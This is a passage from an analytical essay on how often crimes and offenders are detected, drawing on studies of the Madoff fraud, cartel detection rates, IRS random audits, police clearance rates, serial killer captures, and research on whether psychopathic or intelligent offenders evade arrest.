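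SEC staff examined Madoff's firm more than once and failed to find the fraud. Posner reports in *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled* that the agency's inspector general later looked for improper connections between Madoff and the staff involved, and found no evidence of any. The staff had simply never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff's trades were taking place. One request to a clearing house might have ended the scheme. According to ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe*, investigators found that the firm carried out none of its claimed trades during perhaps 13 of the scheme's roughly 20 years.

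The financial crisis ended Madoff's fraud. In late 2008, worried clients asked for billions of dollars that he did not have. That December he confessed to his sons, who went to the authorities.

Madoff's case belongs in the broad count of self-exposure, since his sons' report depended on his confession, but not in the narrow count, because it took a tip to bring the fraud to anyone who could act. No new mistake led him to confess. His returns had looked implausible to outsiders for years, and because he held less than he owed, the scheme was bound to collapse once enough clients wanted their money at the same time. If markets had stayed calm, it could have lasted longer, even with the same warning signs on file at the SEC.

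### Cartels and capture-recapture

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up a market instead of competing. No event like Andersen's collapse has exposed a large random sample of the world's cartels, so economists have borrowed capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals.

Suppose a competition authority catches 100 price-fixing companies and fines them, and all of them go back to fixing prices. The next year it catches 60 companies, including 12 of the original 100. The authority has caught 12% of a group that it knows to be guilty. If it is equally good at catching everyone else, the 60 companies are also 12% of all price-fixers, so there are 500 price-fixers in total, and 440 escaped that year.

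The answer changes if some of the 100 have given up. If only 50 went back to price-fixing, the 12 repeat offenders represent a detection rate of 24%, and the total falls to 250. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, therefore estimated two quantities together. One is p, the chance of catching a company in a given year. The other is φ, the chance that a company remains catchable from one year to the next. For a company that the authority caught in years 1 and 3 but not in years 2 and 4, the probability of that record, given the first capture, is

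φ₁ (1 − p₂) φ₂ p₃ [(1 − φ₃) + φ₃ (1 − p₄)]

The company must have remained catchable through year 2 without being caught, then remained catchable into year 3 and been caught. The square brackets cover the two possible reasons it was not caught in year 4, which are that it was no longer catchable or that it was still catchable but avoided detection. Ormosi wrote such an expression for every company and found the values of p and φ that make the whole set of records most likely.

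The records covered 110 European Commission cases up to 2005, involving 492 companies, of which 94 had offended more than once. The estimated detection rate was below 20% in all but three years, and often below 10%. The later journal version, *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2014), also concluded that the authorities discover less than a fifth of colluding companies. These figures are probably too high, because the method uses only companies that the Commission caught at least once, and including those careful enough never to be caught would lower the average. Large companies can also appear as repeat offenders when separate divisions have each joined a different cartel, which inflates the rate further.

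Only about 29% of companies remained catchable in the year after being caught, compared with 88% in other years. Some of the other 71% presumably stopped colluding or went out of business. Others may have learned to hide their next cartel better. The method can't distinguish between these groups.

An older method estimates the chance of detection from how long discovered cartels lasted. If every cartel has the same constant risk of ending each year, that risk is one divided by the average duration, so an average of six years implies about 17% a year. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, applied a model of this kind to data on US prosecutions and estimated that federal authorities have at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in any given year.

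Many later writers dropped the "at most". Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, showed why it is essential. Cartels also collapse by themselves, for instance when one member undercuts the others, and a cartel's duration doesn't show why it ended. Suppose 17% of cartels end each year. If none collapse and the authorities discover 17% a year, they eventually find every cartel. If about 16% collapse and the authorities discover 1%, about 94% of cartels are never found. The discovered cartels would have the same average duration in both cases. Harrington and Wei conclude that data on the duration of discovered cartels can't show what fraction of cartels escapes.

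The newest estimate, *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026), uses the same approach and has the same problem. It puts the yearly rate of detection in Peru at between 18% and 31%, compared with 10% to 23% in the earlier studies it reviews of the United States, the European Union and Spain. It presents its figure as an upper bound. In this model, a higher rate means only that the recorded cartels were shorter, and records tend to understate how long cartels lasted because the official starting date is often just the date of the earliest surviving evidence.

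These yearly rates should not be compared directly with the one-third from the Andersen study. Under the formula for repeated acts, a cartel with a 15% risk of discovery each year has a 62% chance of being found within six years. If the actual yearly risk is 5%, that chance falls to 26%. The cartel studies support a ceiling on the share of cartels that authorities find each year, but the share that nobody ever finds remains very uncertain.

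### Random tax audits

Tax authorities have a more direct method, which is to audit randomly chosen taxpayers. A random sample includes people whom nobody suspects, so it avoids the bias of studying only those who were caught. The method still depends on auditors recognising evasion.

Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, examined 105,167 random audits that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) carried out for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people had failed to report about 4% to 5% of their income across most of the income distribution. Among the richest 0.01% they found only 0.6%. (Guyton and colleagues count honest mistakes as evasion too, since audits seldom establish intent.)

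The IRS's targeted audits are evidence that the richest taxpayers aren't simply more honest or better advised. In a typical year, the agency audited 17% of the top 0.01% because it had some reason to choose them, and these audits alone found unpaid tax equal to 1.2% of everything the group owed. The estimate from random audits, which are meant to represent the whole group, was below 0.05%.

Offshore bank accounts explain part of the gap. From 2008 the US government put pressure on foreign banks and offered leniency to people who came forward, and tens of thousands of Americans disclosed accounts they had been hiding. Among those who first reported a foreign account between 2009 and 2011, 187 had previously been randomly audited. The auditor had noticed a problem with foreign accounts in fewer than five of those audits.

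That comparison is a little unfair to the auditors. Before the 2009 tax year, they weren't specifically checking whether people had declared foreign accounts. Anyone they did catch would also have had nothing left to disclose later, and so would be missing from the 187. But 41 people with US addresses and accounts in tax havens were audited after the checks began, and auditors again flagged fewer than five. Guyton and colleagues also looked at the full set of random audits, which includes people who were caught, and auditors still found hidden accounts far less often than the later disclosures imply. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% eventually appeared on the lists of people who came forward, and those lists cover only some of the evaders.

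The other large gap is in private businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' personal income, which supply up to half of the highest earners' taxable income. Auditors examining an owner usually checked that the profit the owner reported matched the business's tax return, but not whether the business had reported its profit honestly. When the IRS ran a small programme of random audits on one common type of these businesses, it found about 20% of net income unreported.

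According to the individual audits, the top 1% of earners had 11.4% of all unreported income. Correcting for offshore accounts and private businesses adds between 9 and 33 percentage points to that share. The range is wide because the correction depends on assumptions about evasion that nobody has observed. The correction also applies to a period before foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts to the IRS in 2014.

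Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost, such as the fees for setting up a shell company, to make detection less likely. This is worthwhile for somebody hiding millions of dollars but not for somebody hiding a few thousand in cash income. The random audits worked reasonably well on the small evaders, but they missed so much of the large evaders' hidden income that those people appeared to be among the most honest taxpayers in the country.

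## How many crimes the police solve, and what solves them

Victims of burglary or assault usually know that a crime has occurred, so these crimes are easier to count than fraud or price-fixing. Identifying the offender is harder. Police records show how often officers succeed. Because there is no complete list of crimes, researchers estimate the total by interviewing random samples of the public.

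In 2025, US police cleared 47.4% of the violent crimes and 17.4% of the property crimes reported to them, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Violent crime here means murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, and property crime means burglary, theft and motor vehicle theft. In *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher uses the FBI's monthly data to put the rate for murder alone at about 66.5%, up from about 50% in 2021 and 2022.

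### What a clearance records

Police clear a crime when they arrest someone for it. They can also clear it by "exceptional means" if they have identified the offender but something outside their control, such as the offender's death, prevents an arrest. Neither kind of clearance requires a conviction, so the totals include some crimes for which the police identified the wrong person. The totals also don't show how the police identified the suspect, such as through a neighbour's call, a fingerprint or a confession.

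One arrest can clear many crimes. *The Criminal Investigation Process* (Chaiken, Greenwood and Petersilia, 1976), which summarised a two-year RAND study, found that large police departments claimed from 0.38 to 4.04 clearances per arrest for serious crimes in 1972. Some departments cleared a car theft whenever they recovered the car. An earlier study by Greenwood found that New York precincts claimed between 1 and 20 clearances per burglary arrest, depending on how readily they credited a suspect with other burglaries in the same style. The FBI's 2025 totals still show about 1.2 violent-crime clearances per arrest, partly because they include exceptional clearances.

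Clearance rates can change without any change in how careful offenders are. Asher says the very high murder clearance rates of the 1960s and 1970s "probably shouldn't be believed". He cites the economist Philip Cook, who found that police now need stronger evidence to make an arrest. Asher attributes the recent rise mainly to a fall in the number of murders, while police solve roughly as many as before. Gun murders are harder to solve, and their share of all murders has also fallen, from more than 76% in 2021 and 2022 to about 72% in 2025.

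### Crimes that nobody reports

The police can't solve a crime they never hear about. In the US government's National Crime Victimization Survey, people report what crimes they have experienced and whether the police learned of them. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that the police learned of 30.5% of property crimes against households. The figure was 75% for vehicle thefts, presumably because insurers ask for a police report, but 25% for thefts other than burglary and vehicle theft.

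Multiplying the share reported by the share cleared gives a rough detection rate for property crime:

0.305 × 0.174 = 0.053, or 5.3%

The FBI's total for violent crime leaves out simple assault (an attack without a weapon or serious injury), so the comparison should too. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Nation’s Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (2026) makes the same exclusion. Victims or others reported 60.2% of the remaining violent crimes, which gives 0.602 × 0.474, or about 28.5%.

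Both results combine reporting in 2024 with clearances in 2025. The reporting figures are noisy, partly because they come from only half of the 2024 survey sample; the other half was given a new questionnaire as a test. The share of robberies reported apparently rose from 42% to 73% in a year, while the share of rapes and sexual assaults reported fell from 46% to 24%. Victims' behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much. The share of property crimes reported was much steadier, at 29.9% in 2023.

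A cross-check against a household survey gives a similar answer. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) estimates that households experienced 14.9 million property crimes in 2025, or 13.7 million without vandalism, which the FBI's total excludes. Police cleared 881,295 property crimes that year, or 6.5% of the 13.7 million. The true share is probably lower, because the police figure includes thefts from shops and other businesses, which the survey doesn't cover.

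But the new questionnaire suggests that 5.3% may be too high. For 2024 it found about 30% more property crime than the old one, again leaving out vandalism. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) points out that the difference was generally greater for crimes that victims often don't report. If nobody had reported any of the extra crimes, the share reported would drop to about 23% and the share cleared to about 4%. The final 2025 results, due in 2027, should narrow this range of 4% to 6.5%.

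### From crimes to offenders

By the formula for repeated acts, a thief who runs a 5.3% risk each time has about a 66% chance that police will clear at least one of twenty thefts. If the risk per theft is between 4% and 6.5%, the chance is between about 57% and 74%. For violent crime, at 28.5% per offence, the chance reaches 81% after five offences.

Here too, the formula overstates the chance of being caught if some offenders are much better at crime than others. Suppose a quarter of thieves run a 20% risk of being caught per theft and the rest run a 0.4% risk. The average is still 5.3%. After twenty thefts each, police would have cleared at least one theft by 99% of the clumsy group but by only 8% of the skilled group. Overall, they would have caught about 30% of the thieves, less than half the share the formula predicts.

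The number of crimes each person commits matters too. If a hundred amateurs commit one burglary each and police catch fifty of them, while ten professionals commit 84 each and are never caught, the clearance rate is again 5.3%. Police have caught 45% of the burglars but none of the professionals, who committed nine in ten of the burglaries.

An offender's risk of being caught can also change over time. *Understanding the Geography of Rape through the Integration of Data* describes a serial rapist who, from around 2001, took increasing care to leave no traces. A single identification may also clear a whole series of crimes at once, so twenty clearances might mean that police caught twenty offenders or only one.

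Most recorded crime is unsophisticated. In the FBI's 2025 data, nearly three-quarters of property crimes were thefts other than burglary and vehicle theft, and nearly three-quarters of violent crimes were aggravated assaults. Many of these offenders did little planning, so the average clearance rate probably overstates a skilled offender's risk of being caught when police make the same effort.

But police don't make the same effort in every case. Chaiken and colleagues found from the Kansas City police department's computer records that in 1973 detectives worked on all the homicides but only 30% of residential burglaries and 18% of thefts. Many burglars and thieves may therefore have escaped because nobody looked for them, even if they left plenty of evidence. Police do look for skilled offenders who commit very serious crimes, so the murder clearance rate may be the better comparison for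 them.

### What led police to the offender

RAND did the classic study of what solves cases. Its researchers surveyed police departments across the country, received answers from 153 and visited more than 25. They also examined samples of cleared cases to see whether police could identify the offender from the start. The table gives their results for Kansas City.

| Crime | Arrest at the scene | Identified by victim or witness | Other evidence pointing to one person | Identified later |
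|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 28% | 35% | 11% | 26% |
| Robbery | 28% | 21% | 11% | 40% |
| Aggravated assault | 29% | 63% | 8% | 0% |
| Commercial burglary | 24% | 17% | 17% | 42% |
| Theft | 48% | 9% | 17% | 26% |
| Forgery and fraud | 31% | 20% | 40% | 10% |

Patrol officers, members of the public and detectives doing routine checks also solved most of the cases in the last column. Chaiken and colleagues estimated that special investigative techniques accounted for 1.3% of all clearances in Kansas City, or at most 2.7% allowing for sampling error. The share was higher for homicide, at about 10%. A companion volume, *The Criminal Investigation Process* (Greenwood and Petersilia, 1975), concluded that departments could eliminate or redirect about half of their investigative effort without much loss.

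That conclusion went further than the evidence, because RAND was sorting cases that police had already solved. Easy cases will dominate such a sample whether or not better detectives could have solved some of the unsolved ones. Later studies have compared departments and found that some consistently clear more crime than others. *Developing a training curriculum for investigative supervisors* (2025), a column from the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an association of police leaders, quotes the criminologist Charles Wellford as saying this research shows that the way police organise, investigate and manage homicide cases explains clearance better than the characteristics of the case, offender or victim. PERF develops training for police managers, so it has some interest in this answer, but it cites several independent studies.

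The two findings are compatible. Most solved cases may be easy ones, while better management lets a department solve more of the hard ones.

#### Victims and witnesses

Offenders identified by a victim or witness have often made no mistake. If a man attacks his brother, for example, his brother can name him. According to the FBI's figures for 2025, at least 52% of homicide victims, 73% of assault victims and 25% of robbery victims were related to the offender or knew them in some other way. This helps explain why police clear a much larger share of violent crimes than of thefts, which usually take place when the owner isn't looking.

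Some identifications depend on a criminal's mistake, for example when a robber's mask falls off or he boasts to a friend. Police statistics rarely separate these from cases in which the victim already knew the attacker.

Arrests at the scene are also hard to classify. A burglar who sets off an alarm and stays too long has made a mistake, but one who is spotted by a passing patrol may just have been unlucky.

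#### Physical traces

Offenders' errors matter most in cases solved by physical evidence. A fingerprint left on a window, for example, is a mistake that gloves would have prevented. In RAND's table, evidence pointing to one person accounts for 11% of cleared homicides and 17% of cleared thefts, though some of it may not have been physical. If we assume that all this evidence resulted from errors and that no identification by a victim or witness did, then 17% of theft clearances began with an error if none of the arrests at the scene did, and 66% if all of them did. If the same shares held for property crime today, errors would expose the offender in about 1% to 3.5% of all property crimes. The shares are fifty years old and come from one city, so this range gives only the likely order of magnitude.

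Technology can also turn something harmless into evidence. The man later identified as the Golden State Killer committed 12 murders and at least 45 rapes in California between 1976 and 1986, before police could use DNA to find suspects through their relatives. *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases?* describes how investigators eventually uploaded a DNA profile from one of the crime scenes to genealogy websites, found his relatives and identified him through them. They arrested him in 2018. He could hardly have known in 1976 that leaving DNA behind was a mistake, and his relatives' family research would not have exposed him without the investigators' search.

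Phone records work in a similar way. *Getting the Perpetrator Incorporated and Prioritized in Homicide Investigations* describes the murder of a drug dealer by a regular customer who lived about 75 kilometres away. A witness had seen a man leave and remembered two characters of his number plate, but police got the killer's name only on the 21st day, when they found his phone number in the victim's phone records. If he had made those calls only to buy drugs, they were not a mistake in carrying out the murder, because to avoid leaving that trace he would have had to plan the murder before he first rang the dealer.

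The evidence on cameras is weaker. A reader commenting on Asher's article said that Baltimore's head of criminal investigations had told them cameras, number-plate readers, phones and AI tools explained part of the city's rise in clearances. He also credited better management and more staff, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributed there.

#### Police initiative

A trace that a criminal leaves by mistake is useful only if somebody follows it up. Between 1986 and 1998, one man committed eight sexual attacks in Lafayette, Louisiana. According to *Demonstrating cost-benefit for forensic laboratory resources*, police reopened the cases after laboratory scientists linked them to a single offender, and then found a fingerprint, left years earlier, that nobody had entered in the database. It belonged to a known property criminal, and his DNA matched all eight attacks.

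AP News' *Missteps over years allowed Detroit serial killer to roam free* (2023) reported that evidence from a 2004 rape sat in a Detroit warehouse for years with thousands of other rape kits. In 2018, police arrested the wrong man for a strangling. Even after the state laboratory had linked the real killer's DNA to a death, police didn't seek his arrest until weeks after he had raped another woman. By then he had also killed three more people.

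Nobody knows how many unsolved crimes have usable evidence in storage. *A cost–benefit analysis for use of large SNP panels*, a study of newer DNA methods, assumed that 30% to 50% of the roughly 6,700 murders left unsolved in 2017 had yielded a DNA profile that matched nobody on file, but called this range arbitrary.

The broad count of self-exposure includes these cases if the offender could have avoided leaving the trace, but the narrow count excludes them because investigators had to search for him.

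### How police identified serial killers

Serial killers are a useful test because they repeat a crime that police take very seriously. In *The utilization of forensic science and criminal profiling for capturing serial killers*, White, Lester and colleagues (2011) examined what first drew police attention to 200 serial killers. They concluded that information from the public and surviving victims led to most of the captures, while forensic science mattered more for convicting the killers than for identifying them. The table below shows the full breakdown from Debunking Denialism's *How to Catch a Serial Killer* (2015), a blog post about the study, with its three kinds of surviving victim combined.

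| What brought the killer to police attention | Share of 200 killers |
|---|---|
| Report from family, a friend or an associate | 20.5% |
| Arrest for another offence | 16.5% |
| Link to a crime scene | 16.5% |
| Link to victims, other than through eyewitnesses | 16.5% |
| Victim escaped, survived or was released | 16.5% |
| Caught in the act | 5.5% |
| Killer sent material to police or the media | 2.5% |
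| Killer surrendered and confessed | 2% |
| Witness saw the killer with a victim before the murder | 2% |
| Killer died during an attack | 1.5% |

Read most strictly, the narrow count includes only the 2% of killers who gave themselves up. Adding those who sent material to the police or the media raises it to 4.5%, close to the 5% for workplace fraud. But those killers probably belong in the broad count, because police were already looking for many of them and someone still had to trace the material to its sender.

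The 16.5% whom police arrested for another offence are harder to classify. Officers arrested Ted Bundy for car theft, for example. Committing minor crimes while hiding murders is an unnecessary risk and arguably a mistake, but it leads to an arrest only through ordinary policing. Including these cases would raise the narrow count to 21%.

The broad count is much higher. Surrenders, material sent to others, surviving victims, killers caught in the act and killers who died during an attack add up to 28%, and arrests for other offences bring the total to 44.5%. Some tips and links should also be counted. For example, Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, came to police attention because his family recognised his writing. Other links involved no obvious error by the killer, as when one of John Wayne Gacy's victims told his mother that he was going to see Gacy about a job.

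The study probably understates what forensic science can do now. It appeared seven years before the arrest of the Golden State Killer, and many of its cases date from before police had large DNA databases. White and colleagues also drew on newspapers, true-crime books and encyclopaedias, which may favour killers with dramatic stories.

All 200 killers were known to police, so the percentages are shares of discovered killers and can't show how many others escaped. Kenna Quinet, a criminologist who keeps a database of serial murders, says in Live Science's *How Many Uncaptured Serial Killers Are Out There?* that solved and unsolved cases differ little in geography or victim type. This is some evidence that uncaught killers aren't a wholly different group, but we can infer little from it about their skill. Her count also leaves out murders that nobody has connected. Someone who kills one person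 in one state and two in the next may appear in police files as three unrelated cases.

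## Whether psychopathic, intelligent or careful offenders are caught less often

Criminologists have tested whether psychopathic, intelligent or careful offenders are caught less often. Most of their studies record who was arrested or convicted, but not how the police found them. They can therefore show whether a group of offenders is caught less often, but not whether it makes fewer mistakes.

### What psychopathy is

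Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo's *Psychopathy and dangerousness* describes psychopathy as a personality disorder with three groups of features. Psychopaths manipulate and dominate other people, feel little empathy or remorse, and behave irresponsibly. These traits vary in degree across the whole population, so any line between psychopaths and everyone else is partly a convention.

The most widely used measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which an assessor completes after an interview. Many of the studies cited in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* set the threshold for psychopathy at 30 out of 40 points. Other researchers use self-report questionnaires. One of these, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, gives separate scores for "fearless dominance", which covers boldness, charm and a lack of anxiety, and "self-centered impulsivity", which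 covers recklessness and antisocial behaviour. Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld suggest in *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath* (2014) that fearless dominance may often benefit the person who has it, while impulsivity mostly does harm. Because an offender can be bold without being careless, a single overall score could hide a difference that matters for detection.

Gillespie and colleagues quote an estimate that psychopaths make up about 1% of the general population and 25% of prisoners. Psychopaths may commit more crimes, so these figures don't show that they are easy to catch. Gillespie and colleagues pooled earlier research on about 77,000 people and found a correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and a broad measure of dangerousness that included violence, aggression and reoffending. The checklist used to assess psychopathy also creates part of the link with prison, because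 assessors score some of its items mainly from criminal records. Someone who committed the same crimes but wasn't caught could get a lower score.

### Two meanings of success

Psychologists use "successful psychopath" to mean either a psychopath who commits crimes and avoids conviction, or someone with psychopathic traits who prospers in a career, perhaps without breaking the law. Some psychologists reject the idea altogether, arguing that a personality disorder by definition damages several areas of a person's life.

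Much of the research concerns careers. In one study that Smith and colleagues describe, 121 biographers and other experts rated the personalities of 42 US presidents. Historians tended to give presidents with more fearless dominance higher ratings for leadership and persuasiveness. This may be relevant to politics, but it is not evidence about detection, because a president can be rated highly without having committed a crime that anyone could detect.

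The same three psychologists also wrote *Successful Psychopathy*, a review that found little rigorous evidence linking psychopathic traits to success at work or in relationships. Their criticism applies to claims that psychopaths prosper and doesn't settle whether they avoid being caught. Several years later, *A systematic review on the current conceptualisations of successful psychopathy* (Wallace, Fido and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers still had no agreed definition of successful psychopathy.

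A study of young offenders by Emily Lasko and David Chester shows how much the definition matters. *“Successful” psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses* (Young, 2020) reports that they used seven years of data on 1,354 American adolescents who had committed a serious offence. Every six months, the participants answered questions about their impulse control and any new offences. Those who began with high scores for grandiose and manipulative traits later improved faster at controlling their impulses and suppressing aggression, and the improvement was greater among the "successful" participants. But PsyPost's *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates successful from unsuccessful psychopaths* (2021) reports that the successful psychopathic participants did not fully catch up with their less psychopathic peers.

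But Lasko and Chester defined success as not reoffending. A participant who burgled a house, wasn't caught and admitted it in the next survey would have counted as unsuccessful, although a study of evasion would need to examine people like him. The results are evidence that self-control helps some young people give up crime, but they can't show whether it also helps others hide their crimes.

### Psychopaths outside prison

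For a long time, psychologists studied psychopathy almost entirely in prisoners. If impulsive psychopaths go to prison and patient ones stay out, a study of prisoners will make psychopaths in general look impulsive, which is a form of survivorship bias. In the 1970s the psychologist Cathy Widom tried to avoid this bias by advertising in Boston newspapers for "charming, aggressive, carefree people" who were good at looking after themselves.

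Smith and colleagues describe the people who replied to Widom's advertisements as troublemakers who had largely escaped detection. The figures in *Successful and Unsuccessful Psychopaths* (Gao and Raine, 2010) cast doubt on that description. Of the 28 men in one of Widom's samples, about 18 had been arrested as adults but only about 5 had been convicted, so nearly half had been arrested and then avoided conviction. When other researchers reused the advertisements, 93% of their recruits had already been incarcerated.

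Students were not a reliable alternative. In an early study of medical students with psychopathic traits, seven of the eight "adaptive sociopaths" said they had been arrested, compared with two of the eight in the comparison group. Most later studies of students didn't ask about crime or check court records, so nobody knows how many participants had committed crimes.

#### Gao and Raine's hypothesis

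Adrian Raine and his colleagues recruited people through temporary employment agencies, where they expected to find more psychopaths than usual. They assessed each person with the checklist and looked up official criminal records. They classified high scorers with no convictions as successful psychopaths and those with at least one conviction as unsuccessful.

The first sample had 13 successful psychopaths, 16 unsuccessful ones and 26 people who weren't psychopaths. The successful psychopaths did better than both other groups on a card-sorting test of executive function, the mental abilities people use to plan and to adjust to change. Their heart rates also rose more under stress than those of the unsuccessful psychopaths, who were below the comparison group on both measures. Brain scans of people in the same sample showed reduced grey matter in the prefrontal cortex of the unsuccessful psychopaths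 but not of the successful ones. IQ did not differ between the groups. In a second sample of 23 successful psychopaths, 22 unsuccessful ones and 23 others, only the unsuccessful psychopaths had a weakened brain response to sounds they had to pick out.

Gao and Raine hypothesize that successful psychopaths have normal or better brain function, which helps them notice signs of danger and reach their goals by covert, nonviolent means. They think unsuccessful psychopaths have damaged or weaker brain function, which leads them to take more risks and use violence, and so to attract the police. Both groups lack emotional empathy. If they are right, callousness makes people willing to harm others but has little effect on whether they escape, which depends on their self-control.

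There is little evidence for this, and Gao and Raine call their model very preliminary. A study comparing 13 people with 16 will often miss differences smaller than about one standard deviation, and it tends to exaggerate the size of any difference it does find. Other researchers found that 22 criminal and 16 non-criminal psychopaths were equally poor at recognising fear in faces. Studies of students and of people recruited through advertisements mostly found weaknesses like those of prisoners.

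A clean record is also an ambiguous sign of success, because it can mean that someone evaded the police, committed few crimes or charmed a prosecutor. Gao and Raine recommend that future studies combine official records with what people report about their own crimes. In their own comparisons, people's brains were measured after any convictions, so arrests, prison and drug use may have caused some of the differences.

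More speculatively, they call psychopathic serial killers "semi-successful" because these killers often avoid capture for long periods. In one review they cite, 61 of 63 male serial killers met the checklist's criteria for psychopathy, though in another only four of seven did. Even the higher figure doesn't show that psychopathy helped the killers avoid capture, since all of them were eventually identified and psychopaths may be more likely to kill repeatedly.

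### Do psychopathic traits reduce the risk of arrest?

A direct test has to compare people who have committed similar amounts of crime. Without that comparison, an offender who is hard to catch looks the same in the records as one who rarely offends. The criminologists Blumstein and Cohen pointed out that estimates of offending based on arrests do not account for a possible core of professionals who offend often but are seldom arrested.

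*Psychopathic Personality Traits and the Successful Criminal* (Boccio and Beaver, 2018) examined whether offenders with psychopathic traits are caught less often. It used Add Health, a survey that has followed a large group of Americans from adolescence into adulthood. Participants reported the crimes they had committed and whether police had arrested them, so the data included offenders the police had never caught.

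People with more psychopathic traits committed more crimes and reported more arrests, but they were generally no better at avoiding arrest for a given crime. Committing more crimes raises the chance of being arrested at least once, even if the risk per crime stays the same. At a 5% risk per crime, for example, going from 20 crimes to 40 raises that chance from 64% to 87%. Psychopaths could therefore be overrepresented in prison without being any worse than other offenders at avoiding the police.

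Boccio and Beaver had some reason to expect the opposite result. Earlier research suggested that psychopaths are good at identifying vulnerable victims, and some victims are less likely to report crimes. The finding is good evidence that psychopathic traits as a whole don't give offenders a large advantage, but it has limits. Only about 1% of people are psychopaths, so a survey of the general population mostly compares people with more or fewer of the traits, and includes few who would reach the threshold for the disorder. Manipulative people may also lie about their arrests.

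Different psychopathic traits could also have opposite effects on the risk of arrest that cancel out. Boccio and Beaver cite evidence that charm and manipulativeness are associated with higher intelligence, and callousness with lower intelligence. A charming, patient offender might have a lower risk of arrest than average and a callous, impulsive one a higher risk, even if their overall psychopathy scores were the same.

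#### Convicted and unconvicted sexual offenders

Gibbels, Sinke and colleagues (2019), in *Two Sides of One Coin*, compared 48 men convicted of sexually abusing children with 31 who had committed such abuse but had not been convicted of it. The unconvicted men were no more intelligent, no less impulsive and no different in empathy. They made about as many errors as the convicted men in a test of holding back a response, and brain scans during the test showed no difference between the groups.

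The groups differed most clearly in the number of offences. The convicted men had committed an average of 4.5 against children, compared with 1.9 for the others. Gibbels and colleagues suggest that each further offence gives another victim the chance to tell someone, and that frequent offenders may also grow overconfident and careless. The first explanation could hold even if both groups were equally skilled at avoiding detection.

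These results are less conclusive than they look. The average IQs were 100 and 98, but with so few participants, the unconvicted men's true average could plausibly be as much as ten points higher. Many of the unconvicted men came from a therapy programme, and a man who seeks treatment for his attraction to children may differ from one determined to keep offending in secret. The men also reported their own offences, and those without convictions had more reason to leave some out.

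A later paper, *Relative Impact of Underreporting and Desistance on the Dark Figure*, considers the claim that victims are more likely to report, and courts more likely to convict, men who already have a conviction. It calls these differences possible in theory but unsupported by evidence. The question remains largely open because only a few studies have looked for differences between convicted and unconvicted offenders.

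### Intelligence

Offenders score about 8 points below the population average of 100 on IQ tests. One explanation is that less intelligent people commit more crime. Another, which criminologists call the differential detection hypothesis, is that less intelligent offenders get caught more often and so make up a larger share of the offenders researchers can find.

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether clever delinquents are caught less often, using 13-year-olds from a long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand. They compared the IQs of delinquents known to the police, delinquents with no police record, and children with no history of delinquency. The two delinquent groups did not differ significantly, though those without a record should have had higher IQs if clever delinquents escaped more often. Both groups scored lower than the other children.

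This test is well designed, but its question is narrow. A 13-year-old has had little time to build up a record, and the crimes of children that age seldom need much planning. Intelligence may matter more for an adult hiding a fraud.

Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018), in *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, reported that people in the Add Health survey with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest for their crimes. Two of these researchers had also found no such advantage for people with psychopathic traits in data from the same survey, which makes the contrast more convincing than if the samples were unrelated.

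It is less clear how intelligence helps. A more intelligent offender may leave fewer traces, choose crimes that are harder to solve, or make the same mistakes but talk his way out of an arrest. Teenagers who do well on verbal tests are also more likely to come from families and neighbourhoods that the police treat leniently. Similarly, executives' frauds last longer than those of junior staff, but executives also face less scrutiny.

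#### Oleson's survey

The criminologist James Oleson studied people with extremely high IQs, and describes the research in *Criminal Genius* (Oleson, 2016), a presentation about the work behind his book of the same name. He sent questionnaires to members of a society that admits only the top 0.1% of scorers on IQ tests, to people at elite universities and to high-IQ prisoners in the United States and Britain. The 465 high-IQ participants had an average IQ of 148.7, and a comparison group of 756 people averaged 115.4. Everyone answered questions about 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide, and said whether each had led to an arrest or conviction. Oleson also interviewed 44 people from the high-IQ group.

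According to Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes*, the high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences but significantly fewer convictions for each offence they reported. Marvelli (2017), reviewing *Criminal Genius*, adds that the group was also arrested, prosecuted and sentenced at lower rates, and regards this as some evidence for differential detection, the idea that more intelligent offenders are less likely to be caught.

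The results for violent crime suggest a different explanation. In *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, Oleson and Chappell (2012) looked at eight offences, including robbery, serious assault, homicide and attempted suicide. The high-IQ group had higher rates of offending and arrest than the comparison group, but a lower rate of conviction. Because they committed more offences, they may still have had fewer arrests per offence. But much of their advantage may have come after the police had identified them, for example from better lawyers or from making a better impression in court, which wouldn't show that they made fewer mistakes.

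The survey relies entirely on self-reports. One interviewee claimed responsibility for more than a dozen unsolved murders, and exaggeration by a few people can greatly change the number of convictions per offence. Suppose ten honest offenders each report ten crimes and one conviction, a rate of 10%. If one boaster joins them and invents a hundred crimes with no convictions, the rate falls to 5%. Common minor offences such as illegal copying also lower the rate, because hardly anyone is prosecuted for them, however clumsy the offender.

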